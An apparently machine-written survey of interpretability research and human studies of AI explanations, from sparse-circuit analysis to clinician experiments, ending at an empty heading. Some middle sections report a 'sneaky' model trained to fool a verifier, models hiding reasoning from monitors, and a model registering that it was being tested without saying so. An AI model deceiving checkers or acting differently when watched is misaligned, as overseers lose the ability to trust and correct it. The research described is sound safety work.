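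The circuit for quotation marks is small enough to describe completely. It relies on attention, the mechanism that lets a transformer use information from earlier tokens. Each earlier token has a key, which affects how much attention it gets, and a value, which is the information it passes on. The circuit works as follows:

- A neuron in the first layer detects opening quotation marks. It is positive for both single and double ones.
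- Another neuron in that layer records the type. It is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
- In a later layer, an attention component uses the detector as its key and the type as its value. At the end of the string, it looks back to the opening mark and copies the type.
- A positive value leads the model to predict a double mark, and a negative value a single one.

The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Its four main components have 41 edges to the rest of the model, so the model can also use them for other tasks. Gao and colleagues found that some, but not all, of the nodes had the same meaning throughout the training text.

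The researchers used the circuit for nested lists to predict mistakes they hadn't yet seen. The model averages a bracket signal over all the tokens so far and checks whether the result is high enough, rather than counting open brackets. Suppose the cut-off is 0.15. After ten tokens, a flat list with one open bracket has an average of 0.1 and a nested list with two has 0.2, so the model can tell them apart. After 40 tokens, the nested list's average is only 0.05, so the model should mistake it for a flat one. The model did fail on long nested lists, as did dense models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in a comment also made the model mistake a flat list for a nested one.

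These predictions are good evidence that the researchers understood the circuit, because a merely plausible account would probably have failed on new cases. But they analysed only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. In the third, which tracks a variable's type, they could interpret only some parts.

### The price of sparsity

In models with the same total number of weights, increasing the share of weights that were zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. So for models of a given size, accuracy trades off against interpretability.

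Larger models had a better trade-off between loss and circuit size. When Gao and colleagues made a model wider but kept the number of nonzero weights the same, both its loss and its circuits shrank. The wider model has more places to put the same number of connections, and fewer connections per neuron. Training on more text also lowered the loss, but it generally made the circuits larger, as expected if greater accuracy makes models harder to understand.

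The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both in training and in use. Gao and colleagues think better software could reduce the computation needed, but they don't expect models of this kind to rival the best dense ones. They also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

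These results are evidence against a general rule that accurate models must be opaque, at least for simple tasks. They also show why developers still build opaque models, since a company with a fixed budget could get smaller circuits only by accepting much worse predictions. Nobody knows whether the method would work for harder tasks. Gao and colleagues think capable language models might do complex things in ways that have no simple description.

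Using a sparse model to study a dense one might take less computation. Researchers trained a sparse model to match an already trained dense model, along with extra layers called bridges that translate between the two models' activity. In one test, the prompt contained a double quotation mark. The researchers changed the sparse model's record of the mark's type to "single" and used a bridge to apply the change to the dense model, which then became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar test with colons had a weaker effect, and the researchers describe this work as preliminary.

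### Reading one weight at a time

A circuit shows what a weight does in one task, but the weight may do other things elsewhere. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, looked for descriptions that hold across all the text a model was trained to handle. They set one weight to zero, found where in a body of text the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write up to 100 short rules for when the weight matters. One weight mattered mainly around words such as "called" and "shouted".

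They tested each rule by restoring the weight only at the positions it picked out. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.010. If restoring it where the rule applies leaves an increase of 0.002, the rule accounts for 80% of the effect. If restoring it everywhere else leaves an increase of 0.009, those other positions account for 10%. The rule's score is the lower of 80% and 90% (100% − 10%), or 80%. To pass, a rule must score at least 75% and apply to no more than half of all positions. The limit on positions excludes rules such as "the weight always matters".

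The table gives the share of nonzero weights with a passing rule. The last column counts only weights that passed reliably on ten more samples of text.

| Model | Same text | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model of children's stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense model of children's stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
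| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models are the fairest comparison because they have the same design and differ mainly in sparsity. Sparse training made reliable rules about six times as common, but over 90% of the sparse model's nonzero weights still had no reliable rule. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it does. The results for Pythia-70m show how misleading an explanation can be when researchers test it on the same text they used to write it. On that text, 12% of the model's weights seemed to have an explanation, but nearly all of these explanations failed the strictest test.

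### Neurons in ordinary networks

Some researchers think ordinary dense networks are much more readable than the field has assumed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that earlier researchers, including Cammarata, misread the evidence for superposition. Part of the evidence comes from GoogLeNet, the oldest network in the 2023 vision study. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after Cammarata retrained it with later design improvements, keeping the size and training data the same.

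Engineers had developed those improvements to help deep layers learn, so in this case the same changes improved both learning and readability. Versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes were all broadly readable. In a small version, one neuron might respond to many kinds of car, while a larger version had separate neurons for particular kinds.

Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting a neuron's positive and negative outputs separately. About 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Some apparent mixtures of functions can be explained by how the neuron developed. For example, one neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and then also responded to "do it yourself". In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons in an earlier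 model interpretable by its most generous measure.

These figures come from preliminary audits, and Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. The percentages depend on what counts as one job and on whether weak responses count. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study with more detailed tests, also concludes that neurons have concise descriptions that predict when they will fire. According to a summary in the forum post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of model raised its loss by only 2.9%. The post adds that nobody outside the leading companies can tell whether the findings apply to those companies' unpublished models.

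Most neurons in a dense network could be readable even if hardly any of the weights are, because a neuron can have a clear function while thousands of small connections produce its output. In Lipton's terms, such a network would be largely decomposable, because a person could name its parts, but not simulatable. The weight study also used small models and a different test, so its results are not directly comparable with those for neurons.

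### Training for solutions that people can check

Training can also make language models' written reasoning harder to follow. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, trained models at OpenAI to solve grade-school mathematics problems. When they rewarded the models only for correct answers, the models became more accurate but their solutions became harder to check. People with limited time made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as judging those from less heavily trained models.

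The researchers then added a small model, the verifier, trained to predict whether a solution was correct. They rewarded a "helpful" model for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" model for wrong solutions that it accepted. Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool. People, who had taken no part in the training, also got better at checking the helpful model's solutions but worse at spotting the sneaky model's errors. The helpful model became more accurate, but less so than a model they trained only for correct answers. The researchers called this difference a legibility tax.

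This is fairly direct evidence that training for accuracy alone can make a model's output harder to understand, though only for short problems with known answers. More recent models raise a related concern because they can solve problems without writing down their reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at doing this than earlier Claude models. It also cites OpenAI's finding that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone who reads only what these models write may therefore miss more of how they reached an answer.

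### From complete accounts to monitoring

In their November 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what researchers know about how they do it, and warn that the gap may widen as models grow. They also doubt whether current methods are good enough to catch the failures that matter most for safety, such as a model behaving well in tests to hide different aims.

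Two leading teams have moved away from trying to explain whole networks. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. A year later, Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic, where the team now focuses on work that should help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey said that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, but translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable.

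*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method in which one language model turns a list of numbers from inside a neural network into a written description, and another tries to recover the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for a close match, so a description that leaves out important information should get a lower reward. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method uncovered cases in which the model's internal activity indicated that it was being tested, but its written output didn't mention this.

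Such a description is a post-hoc explanation, and the training doesn't explicitly reward faithfulness. The two models could in principle learn wording that lets them recover the numbers but misleads a human reader, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their main findings with other methods. Some of the monitors Anthropic runs on its models are already based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but Lindsey says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

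## Interviews and field studies of people who work with opaque models

Knowing what a neuron or a circuit does can help an engineer find a fault in a model, but it probably won't help a nurse decide whether to act on a warning. HCI researchers therefore ask who needs to know what, and for which task. This movement is called human-centred explainable AI and has its own workshop at CHI, a leading HCI conference. *Explanations as Dialogues* (Mathur and Desai, 2026) describes it as a shift from asking whether an explanation is faithful to the model to asking whether it is useful to a person. Much of the evidence comes from interviews and from watching people at work.

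### How people explain things to each other

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) objected that most researchers relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. Miller surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and drew four main findings.

People ask *contrastive* questions. Someone who asks why an event happened usually wants to know why it happened instead of something else, though they may not say what. "Because she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it closed, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, because being hot is a reason to do either.

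Miller also imagines a program that identifies insects and spiders from a simplified table of features, which includes these rows:

| | Legs | Eyes | Wings | Stinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beetle | 6 | 2 | 2 | No |
| Bee | 6 | 5 | 4 | Yes |
| Fly | 6 | 5 | 2 | No |

A companion paper, *Explainable AI* (2017), points out that contrastive questions are often easier to answer than a plain "why", because the explainer only needs to know how the two cases differ. For example, if someone asks why an animal is a fly and not a beetle, the answer is that it has five eyes. If they ask why it isn't a bee, the answer is that it has two wings and no stinger.

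SHAP always explains an applicant's score by contrasting it with the average score, but a refused applicant may want to know why a neighbour with similar debts got a loan.

Explanations are also *selective*. The space shuttle Challenger could not have exploded in 1986 without both faulty seals and oxygen in the air, but people name the seals as the cause because oxygen is present at every launch. And people want *causes* more than statistics. A student who asks why they got 50% on an exam won't be satisfied by hearing that most of the class got about 50%.

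Finally, explanations are *social*. The explainer considers what the other person already knows, and that person can ask more questions. In Miller's example, a user asks why a program labelled an image as a spider rather than a beetle, and learns that the animal has eight legs. The user then asks where the rule that spiders have eight legs came from, and why the label wasn't "octopus". A chart of the image's features would not answer these questions, because the answers come from the training data and the program's purpose.

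These findings describe the explanations people like, which aren't always the ones most likely to be true. In one experiment Miller reports, participants were told that a patient had gained weight and felt tired and sick, and they preferred a single cause, pregnancy, to three separate causes. In a similar experiment, many participants still chose a single cause after learning how common each illness was, even though a combination of illnesses was more likely. Miller suggests that a designer who mainly wants to build trust might sometimes do better with a convincing explanation than with a more probable one. This is risky with opaque models, because a convincing explanation can also lead people to accept a wrong prediction.

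### The questions users ask

*Questioning the AI* (Liao, Gruen and Miller, 2020) turned this approach into a practical tool by listing nine kinds of question that users might ask and that existing methods could at least partly answer. (Miller here is Sarah Miller, not the Tim Miller who wrote the survey.) The examples below apply the list to the lender's model.

| Kind of question | Example | Possible source of an answer |
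|---|---|---|
| Input | Which past loans did the model learn from? | Description of the data |
| Output | What does the score mean, and how should I use it? | Description of the system |
| Performance | How often is the model wrong? | Test results |
| How | What does it generally base its scores on? | Ranking of inputs, or a simple approximate model |
| Why | Why did this applicant get a low score? | Feature attribution |
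| Why not | Why didn't this applicant get a high score? | Comparison with an approved applicant |
| What if | What if there were no late payments? | Running the model on changed inputs |
| How to be that | What is the least that would have to change for approval? | Search for the smallest change |
| How to still be this | How much could the debts fall without changing the refusal? | Search for the largest change |

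They then interviewed 20 designers and user-experience specialists at IBM about what users of their products wanted to know. The interviews produced 170 user questions, 124 of which fit the nine kinds. The rest included questions about how the system would change over time, what its terms meant and how other people had experienced it.

"Why" questions came up for every product and often ranked near the top. Users tended to ask them after a surprising result, which fits the finding in *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) that people request explanations when something seems abnormal. Users often asked why they hadn't got the result they expected, and designers struggled to find tools that could answer. One designer had tried LIME on a model that predicted clothing sales. LIME attributed a poor forecast to the trousers' boot cut, but it didn't show whether a skinny cut would have sold better.

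Performance repeatedly ranked at the bottom, which surprised the researchers. Designers thought accuracy figures meant little to many users and might not match those users' experience. Users were more interested in the kinds of mistakes the system made and whether it was good enough for a particular purpose.

The reason for a prediction often mattered because it determined what to do next. A supply-chain manager can do nothing about a predicted delay caused by bad weather, but might fix a smaller problem with a phone call. A designer of a clinical tool said that doctors already knew how to choose treatments and needed help with everything around that decision.

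All of this is second-hand evidence from designers at one company. *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (2021) followed up by directly asking nine doctors and research nurses, all potential users of a system for predicting adverse events. People may also not ask for things they have never seen. "What if" questions were rare in the IBM interviews, but few products could answer them, and several designers saw uses for them after reading the cards.

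### Builders, breakers and consumers

For *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020), Hong, Hullman and Bertini interviewed 22 people, most of them data scientists, at 20 companies in fields such as banking, healthcare and manufacturing. They distinguished three roles: builders, who develop the models; breakers, such as doctors, product managers and legal auditors, who look for problems in them; and consumers, who use the results.

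Work on interpretability began before the model was built. Builders asked breakers which inputs made sense, and some banks documented the meaning of every input for their compliance staff. During development, builders compared versions of a model and tried it on unusual cases. One builder found that LIME's results varied greatly between runs. SHAP was more consistent, but this builder cautioned that it was still an estimate. After launch, builders had to trace errors that might come from the data supply rather than the model.

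Consumers wanted different things depending on their jobs. Bank staff who arrange loans for a living wanted to know how to turn a refusal into an approval. Doctors told one data scientist that they always looked at the same five things, so a list of the model's top ten inputs was little use to them unless it included those five. Another team guaranteed that higher grades or test scores would never reduce an applicant's score. This guarantee rules out a kind of error that users care about, though it doesn't explain any single prediction.

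Builders also used explanations to persuade colleagues. One said that winning the trust of legal and compliance staff gave builders more freedom to choose models. That gives builders a reason to prefer convincing explanations to critical ones. One interviewee worried that people were trusting AI mainly because those around them did.

Hong and colleagues recruited people through acquaintances and referrals who had dealt with interpretability problems or had to communicate their models' results to others. So their study is good evidence that these needs exist, but it can't show how common they are. They also heard about most breakers and consumers from the builders.

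### Data scientists who misread the charts

For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched people use explanations, because interviews can't show whether people who ask for explanations use them well. They first asked six data scientists about common problems in their work, then planted most of these problems in 1994 US census data that developers use to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. For example, they replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age, as a careless analyst might do with missing values. A model trained on this data wrongly learns that being 38 makes a high income much more likely.

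Eleven data scientists examined the data and a model, using either an EBM's own curves or SHAP charts of boosted trees. They received credit for noticing a problem if they expressed any confusion or suspicion about it.

| Problem | Participants who noticed, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| Old data may not fit the present | 10 |
| A few wrong predictions aren't enough to show how to improve the model | 8 |
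| Missing ages filled in with 38 | 4 |
| Two inputs contain the same information | 3 |
| Working hours grouped arbitrarily | 3 |
| One category appears under several names | 1 |

Participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems on average, but rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant using the EBM, a readable model, saw that age 38 had the largest positive effect on income. This was a sign of an error, but the participant, who didn't know why age 38 had this effect, concluded that it "makes sense".

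Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. Depending on the chart, only 2% to 6% could accurately describe what its score axis meant, and about half misunderstood it completely. Some participants saw charts with rearranged labels that made the least important inputs appear most important. These participants had less confidence in the model but were no less likely to call it ready for use. Overall, about two-thirds of those surveyed rated the model ready. People with more experience tended to be more cautious.

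Participants who saw the EBM's charts read them more accurately and with less effort than those who saw SHAP's. This supports using readable models, although one of the researchers, Rich Caruana, helped develop the EBM. The participants also had nothing at stake and were unfamiliar with the data. A census analyst might have recognised the problem with age at once.

### Opaque tools in daily use

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, an algorithm helps child welfare workers decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. It gives each report a score from 1 to 20, based on the estimated chance that the authorities will remove the child from home within two years. For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues interviewed the workers and observed them using the algorithm. The workers had little information about how it calculated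 the scores, and they compared the scores with details from the call that the algorithm didn't have. Some disagreed with its aim, because they were trying to judge whether a child was safe now, not what might happen over two years. The workers also felt pressure from their organisation about how they used the scores.

A feature attribution could have helped a worker see which records had raised the score, but the model would still have been predicting something other than what the worker had to decide.

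In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) studied radiologists in three departments of a large US hospital. One department used an AI tool to look for breast cancer, another to look for lung cancer, and the third to estimate the age of children's bones. In all three, the tool's results often differed from the radiologists' first judgment and came with no explanation, which made the radiologists less certain. Only the lung cancer radiologists regularly used the results in their final judgments. They had developed ways of questioning the results, such as going back to the image to work out what the tool might have detected. In the other two departments, radiologists mostly kept their first judgment, so the hospital gained little from those tools.

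*"The Human Body Is a Black Box"* (Sendak, Elish and colleagues, 2020) describes another approach at Duke University Hospital, where Sepsis Watch uses deep learning to warn of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The developers worked with clinicians to define the problem, tested the model on the hospital's own patients, and kept asking for feedback after launch, rather than relying on explanations of the model's predictions. Specially trained nurses monitored the warnings and phoned the emergency doctors, so a doctor who doubted a warning could discuss the patient with the nurse. The doctors remained responsible for diagnosis and treatment.

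Sepsis Watch shows that clinicians will work with an opaque model under the right conditions. But its developers wrote the account, and clinicians can accept a tool that doesn't help patients. Field studies also can't isolate the effect of opacity. For example, the three radiology departments had different tools and tasks, so the lung specialists' questioning may not be the only reason they used their tool. A controlled experiment is needed to test whether an explanation would have improved the decisions.

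### Validation instead of explanation

Some researchers conclude that developers should prove that opaque tools work rather than try to explain them. The philosopher Alex John London made this case for medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, while plausible theories about mechanisms have led them to use treatments that turned out to be useless or harmful. London therefore argues that careful testing for a specific use is a better reason to rely on a model than an explanation of how it works.

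Afroogh and colleagues extended this position in February 2026. They want domain experts to certify systems whose predictions agree with established knowledge and real outcomes. They separate trust, a feeling of confidence in a system, from reliance, depending on a system because it performs consistently. In their view, reliance doesn't require users to understand the system. They accept that post-hoc tools can help developers find bugs, and support interpretable models.

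They also argue that explaining a black box is paradoxical. If people could understand a second model that matched the original completely, the original would no longer be a black box. So an explanation must be unfaithful, or at least nobody can know that it is faithful. This seems too strong, because an explanation can be true without being complete. Running the lender's 400 trees again with no late payments shows exactly what the model would output without them, even though the rest of the model stays opaque.

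The main objection to relying on validation is that a model can pass its tests and then fail in a new setting. Kaur and colleagues' two models were each about 90% accurate on test data that contained the same false ages as the training data. At a company that handled missing ages differently, the rule about 38-year-olds would produce errors that the test had not revealed. Many of the people Hong and colleagues interviewed said that overall statistics weren't enough to validate a model, and one doctor was especially concerned with preventing rare but catastrophic mistakes.

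In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested a sepsis model sold by the software company Epic on patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model's AUC was 0.63, lower than the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

London could reply that more validation exposed this problem, and that every hospital should test a model on its own patients. That is good advice, but collecting enough outcomes takes time, especially for rare events or loans that run for years. Reading a model can reveal some errors, such as the asthma rule in the pneumonia model, before anyone is harmed. But it is unreliable, since only four of the 11 data scientists noticed the problem with age. The two kinds of check catch different errors, so it makes sense to use both when mistakes are serious.

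### When people want an explanation

Even a good explanation has no effect if nobody reads it. *Not All Explanations Are Sought* (Beretta and Rinzivillo, 2026) applies a psychological theory in which people look for information when they expect it to help them act, make them feel better or improve their understanding. Someone planning their finances may skip a section on a forecast's limitations because it would make them anxious. Another person may keep asking why a forecast is unfavorable, although they can't change the outcome. People who have used a system for weeks may think they already understand it, and so ignore an explanation that would correct their misunderstanding.

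Explanations are harder to time for AI agents, which carry out many steps on a user's behalf. An explanation before the agent starts may overwhelm the user, and one during the task may be distracting, but one afterwards comes too late to prevent harm. Beretta and Rinzivillo offer a theory without new data, so how often each problem occurs is still unknown.

Mathur and Desai argue that researchers should study explanations as conversations, because many people now use AI through chat. They illustrate this with invented scenarios based on earlier studies. In one, a health app tells Margaret, who is 72, to talk to her doctor. When she asks why, it lists her average blood pressure, the number of days she felt tired and a score for how regularly she takes her medicine. The figures are accurate, but they confuse her, and she doesn't mention them at her next appointment. A better system might have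 given her one point at a time and checked whether she understood.

Conversation can also make a false explanation more convincing. In another scenario, a travel assistant tells David that it recommended a destination because he had mentioned travelling with a child and liking the outdoors. The explanation sounds reasonable, but he can't tell whether those remarks affected the recommendation or the assistant produced the explanation afterwards.

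In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) asked ten people how they recognise fake product reviews. The ten people looked for things like personal detail, a coherent story and believable emotion. The researchers then had a language model explain a fake-review detector's decisions in these terms. In a test with 166 participants, people found these explanations more understandable, satisfying, trustworthy and persuasive than highlighted words, and the explanations seemed to them to support a decision better.

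Highlighted words are a weak baseline for this task because real and fake reviews use much the same vocabulary. The ratings also didn't measure whether the explanations matched how the detector worked. The detector may have relied on patterns unrelated to personal detail or emotion, in which case the explanations describe people's way of judging reviews more accurately than the detector's.

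## Experiments on whether explanations improve people's decisions

People may like an explanation, as they did in Naveed and colleagues' test with fake reviews, without making better decisions because of it. To test whether explanations improve decisions, researchers have people judge cases with known answers and give them different kinds of help, often assigned at random.

### The standard design

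A complete experiment measures accuracy in four conditions: a person alone, the model alone, a person who sees the model's prediction, and a person who sees the prediction with an explanation. The effect of the explanation is the difference in accuracy between the last two conditions. A person and a model achieve complementary performance if accuracy in either of those conditions is higher than in both of the first two.

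Overreliance has to be calculated separately, as the share of the model's wrong answers that the person accepts. Underreliance is the share of the model's correct answers that the person rejects.

Suppose loan officers judge 100 past applications, saying whether each borrower repaid. The officers alone are right about 80 and the model about 84. The invented results for officers who work with the model look like this:

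| | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Model right (84 cases), officer accepts | 78 | 82 |
| Model wrong (16 cases), officer accepts | 8 | 12 |
| Model wrong (16 cases), officer rejects | 8 | 4 |
| Correct decisions | 86 | 86 |
| Overreliance | 8/16 = 50% | 12/16 = 75% |
| Underreliance | 6/84 = 7% | 2/84 = 2% |

Both groups show complementary performance, since 86 is more than 84 and 80. Officers who saw the explanation accepted more of the model's predictions, whether right or wrong. They therefore made four more correct decisions where the model was right and four fewer where it was wrong, which left the total number of correct decisions unchanged.

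If the officers alone were right about only 60 cases, an explanation that persuaded them to accept all the model's recommendations would raise that number to 84. This would look like a success, but the lender would do just as well using the model without the officers. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found this problem in the earlier experiments that seemed to favour explanations. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with help from a model and its explanations, but the model alone was right 87% of the time.

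### Showing people the model's formula

An interpretable model doesn't need a separate explanation, so researchers can test its value by showing or hiding its workings. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) did this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, with four experiments and 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the sale prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a linear model. The model used either two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and participants saw either its full formula or only its predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so only the presentation of the model differed.

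The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about 250 of whom worked without a model. Those who saw the two-input formula were best at guessing what the model would predict, but they followed its predictions no more closely than people who used the eight-input model as a black box. Following the predictions more closely would have helped, because on ordinary apartments the model alone was more accurate than the people using it.

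The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms. The formula added $350,000 per bathroom, so it valued a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms $700,000 higher than the same apartment with one bathroom. People who could see the formula stayed closer to this inflated prediction than people who could not. For the other apartment, which had actually been sold, people with any version of the model made worse estimates than people without one, and seeing the formula made the errors even larger. A second experiment, with 750 new people and prices typical of the whole country, gave much the same results.

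Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the unusual number of bathrooms. They tested this on another 800 people by warning half of them that an apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. Without the warning, people who saw the formula did worse than those who did not, as before, but with the warning the two groups did not differ significantly.

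The remaining experiment measured how far people moved towards the model after making their own estimate first:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

A person who first estimates $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,000,000 and settles on $900,000 has moved halfway to the prediction and scores 0.5. People gave the two-input model with a visible formula no more weight than the eight-input black box. They also gave the black box about the same weight when the researchers labelled it a "human expert".

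These results come from one linear model and from people with no special knowledge of property. They also cover only one use of a readable model, judging cases one at a time. The researchers themselves found another use for the formula when they saw from its coefficients that it would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they designed the unusual apartments accordingly.

### Why ratings and proxy tasks mislead

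Many researchers save time by asking people to rate explanations or by using a proxy task, such as guessing what the model will predict. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether either method gives the same results as an experiment with real decisions.

The researchers showed people photographs of 24 meals and asked whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients. A simulated model gave answers that were right 75% of the time, with two kinds of explanation. One showed four meals that the model had classed as similar, and the other listed the ingredients it had recognised. When the model was wrong, a careful person could often see why. For example, it had matched churros with chocolate to sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce.

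In the proxy task, 183 people were given the true fat content and predicted the model's answer. They got 64% right with either explanation, and 62% preferred the explanation that showed similar meals. Another 102 people made the real decision, and 63% of those who saw both explanations preferred the one that listed ingredients. The preferences in the proxy task therefore did not predict which explanation people would prefer when they used the model.

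People's preferences were also a poor guide to their accuracy. When the model was wrong, people were right 63% of the time with similar meals but only 48% with the list of ingredients, which they liked and trusted more. A designer who relied on the ratings would have chosen the explanation with which people caught fewer errors. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

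They suggest that a proxy task forces people to study the explanation, whereas people making a real decision can ignore it. In a separate study, they asked 11 people to think aloud while making the real decision. Eight preferred the similar meals, as most people had in the proxy task, perhaps because talking also made them focus on the explanation.

Explanations improved overall accuracy in this experiment. People were right 46% of the time on their own, which is no better than guessing, 68% when they saw the model's predictions, and 74% when they also saw explanations. The model itself was right 75% of the time, so people with explanations still did no better than the model. The groups without explanations were also small, with 18 people working on their own and 19 seeing only predictions.

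Researchers still evaluate explanations by ratings. In *Explaining AI Without Code*, Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) added SHAP and two other explanation methods to software for people who don't program, then tested them with ten novices and ten experts. At least 80% completed each task, such as producing and interpreting a SHAP chart, and novices tended to rate the explanations higher than experts did. The test is useful for finding out whether people can operate the software, but it doesn't show whether they would make better decisions with it. The novices' higher ratings could even be a warning sign.

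### When the model is no better than its users

Bansal and colleagues designed an experiment in which blindly following the model would not be the best strategy. They chose cases on which the model was about as accurate as an average person, so that people could correct the model's mistakes and use its answers to correct their own. Participants judged whether each of 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews was positive, or answered 20 logic questions from practice material for the US law school admission test. The researchers recruited 1,626 people and kept about 100 per condition after screening. They also paid a bonus for accuracy above the model's on the reviews.

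For the reviews, most explanations used LIME to highlight the words that had influenced the model. No automatic method could explain the logic questions well, so a researcher wrote short arguments, including some for wrong answers. The comparison group saw the model's prediction and its confidence, which made the test stronger than if they had seen only the prediction.

On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the model 84%. Together they were right 89% of the time without explanations and 88% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the other two tasks, people and models together were also more accurate than either alone, and explanations again made no significant difference.

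As in the loan example, the averages hid opposite effects. Explanations made people more accurate when the model was right. When it was wrong, explaining its answer made them less accurate on the beer reviews and logic questions. Although an expert had prepared the written arguments, they were no less misleading than the highlighted words.

Bansal and colleagues also tried highlighting evidence for both possible answers whenever the model was unsure. People then agreed with the model less often in those cases, as intended, but their overall accuracy didn't improve, since doubting a prediction helps only if the person can find a better answer.

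The book reviews were an exception. When the model was wrong about a review, people who saw its explanation were about five points more accurate than those who saw only its confidence. Most people could judge these reviews correctly without help, so the model's errors may have been obvious enough to make them wary of it. This suggests the same kind of explanation can increase or reduce overreliance, depending on how easily people can see the model's mistakes for themselves.

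### Clinicians with a biased model

Most of these participants were online workers with little at stake, so professionals might do better. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, each with symptoms, test results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

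The clinicians judged two cases alone and six with a model's predictions. Three of the six predictions came from a standard model and three from one that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia if the patient was 80 or older, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. About half the clinicians also saw a heat map showing which parts of the X-ray the model had used. For a biased model, the map highlighted irrelevant areas, such as low-density bones, which are common in old age.

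The clinicians' accuracy alone was 73.0%. The table shows how it changed with each model, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With a biased model, clinicians who saw the heat map did 2.3 points better than those who didn't, but the interval for this difference was −2.7 to 7.2. The heat maps may therefore have had no effect or prevented a fair part of the damage, but they didn't prevent most of it. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected clinicians to notice such obvious faults. The biased predictions mainly led clinicians to diagnose conditions that patients didn't have.

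The participants were younger than average for the profession, and they answered a web survey rather than treating patients. Specialists might also read heat maps better. But the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which heat maps gave little benefit to 35 neurosurgeons, who read 25 brain scans each. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% unaided to 87.7% with a model's predictions, then to 88.5% with heat maps, and the last increase wasn't statistically significant.

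Some medical studies report better results but don't test the harder case, in which the AI's advice is wrong. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, participants saw only correct advice. An explanation that made people accept all advice would appear to work very well in such a study, so the study can't measure overreliance.

### Mazes and the effort of checking

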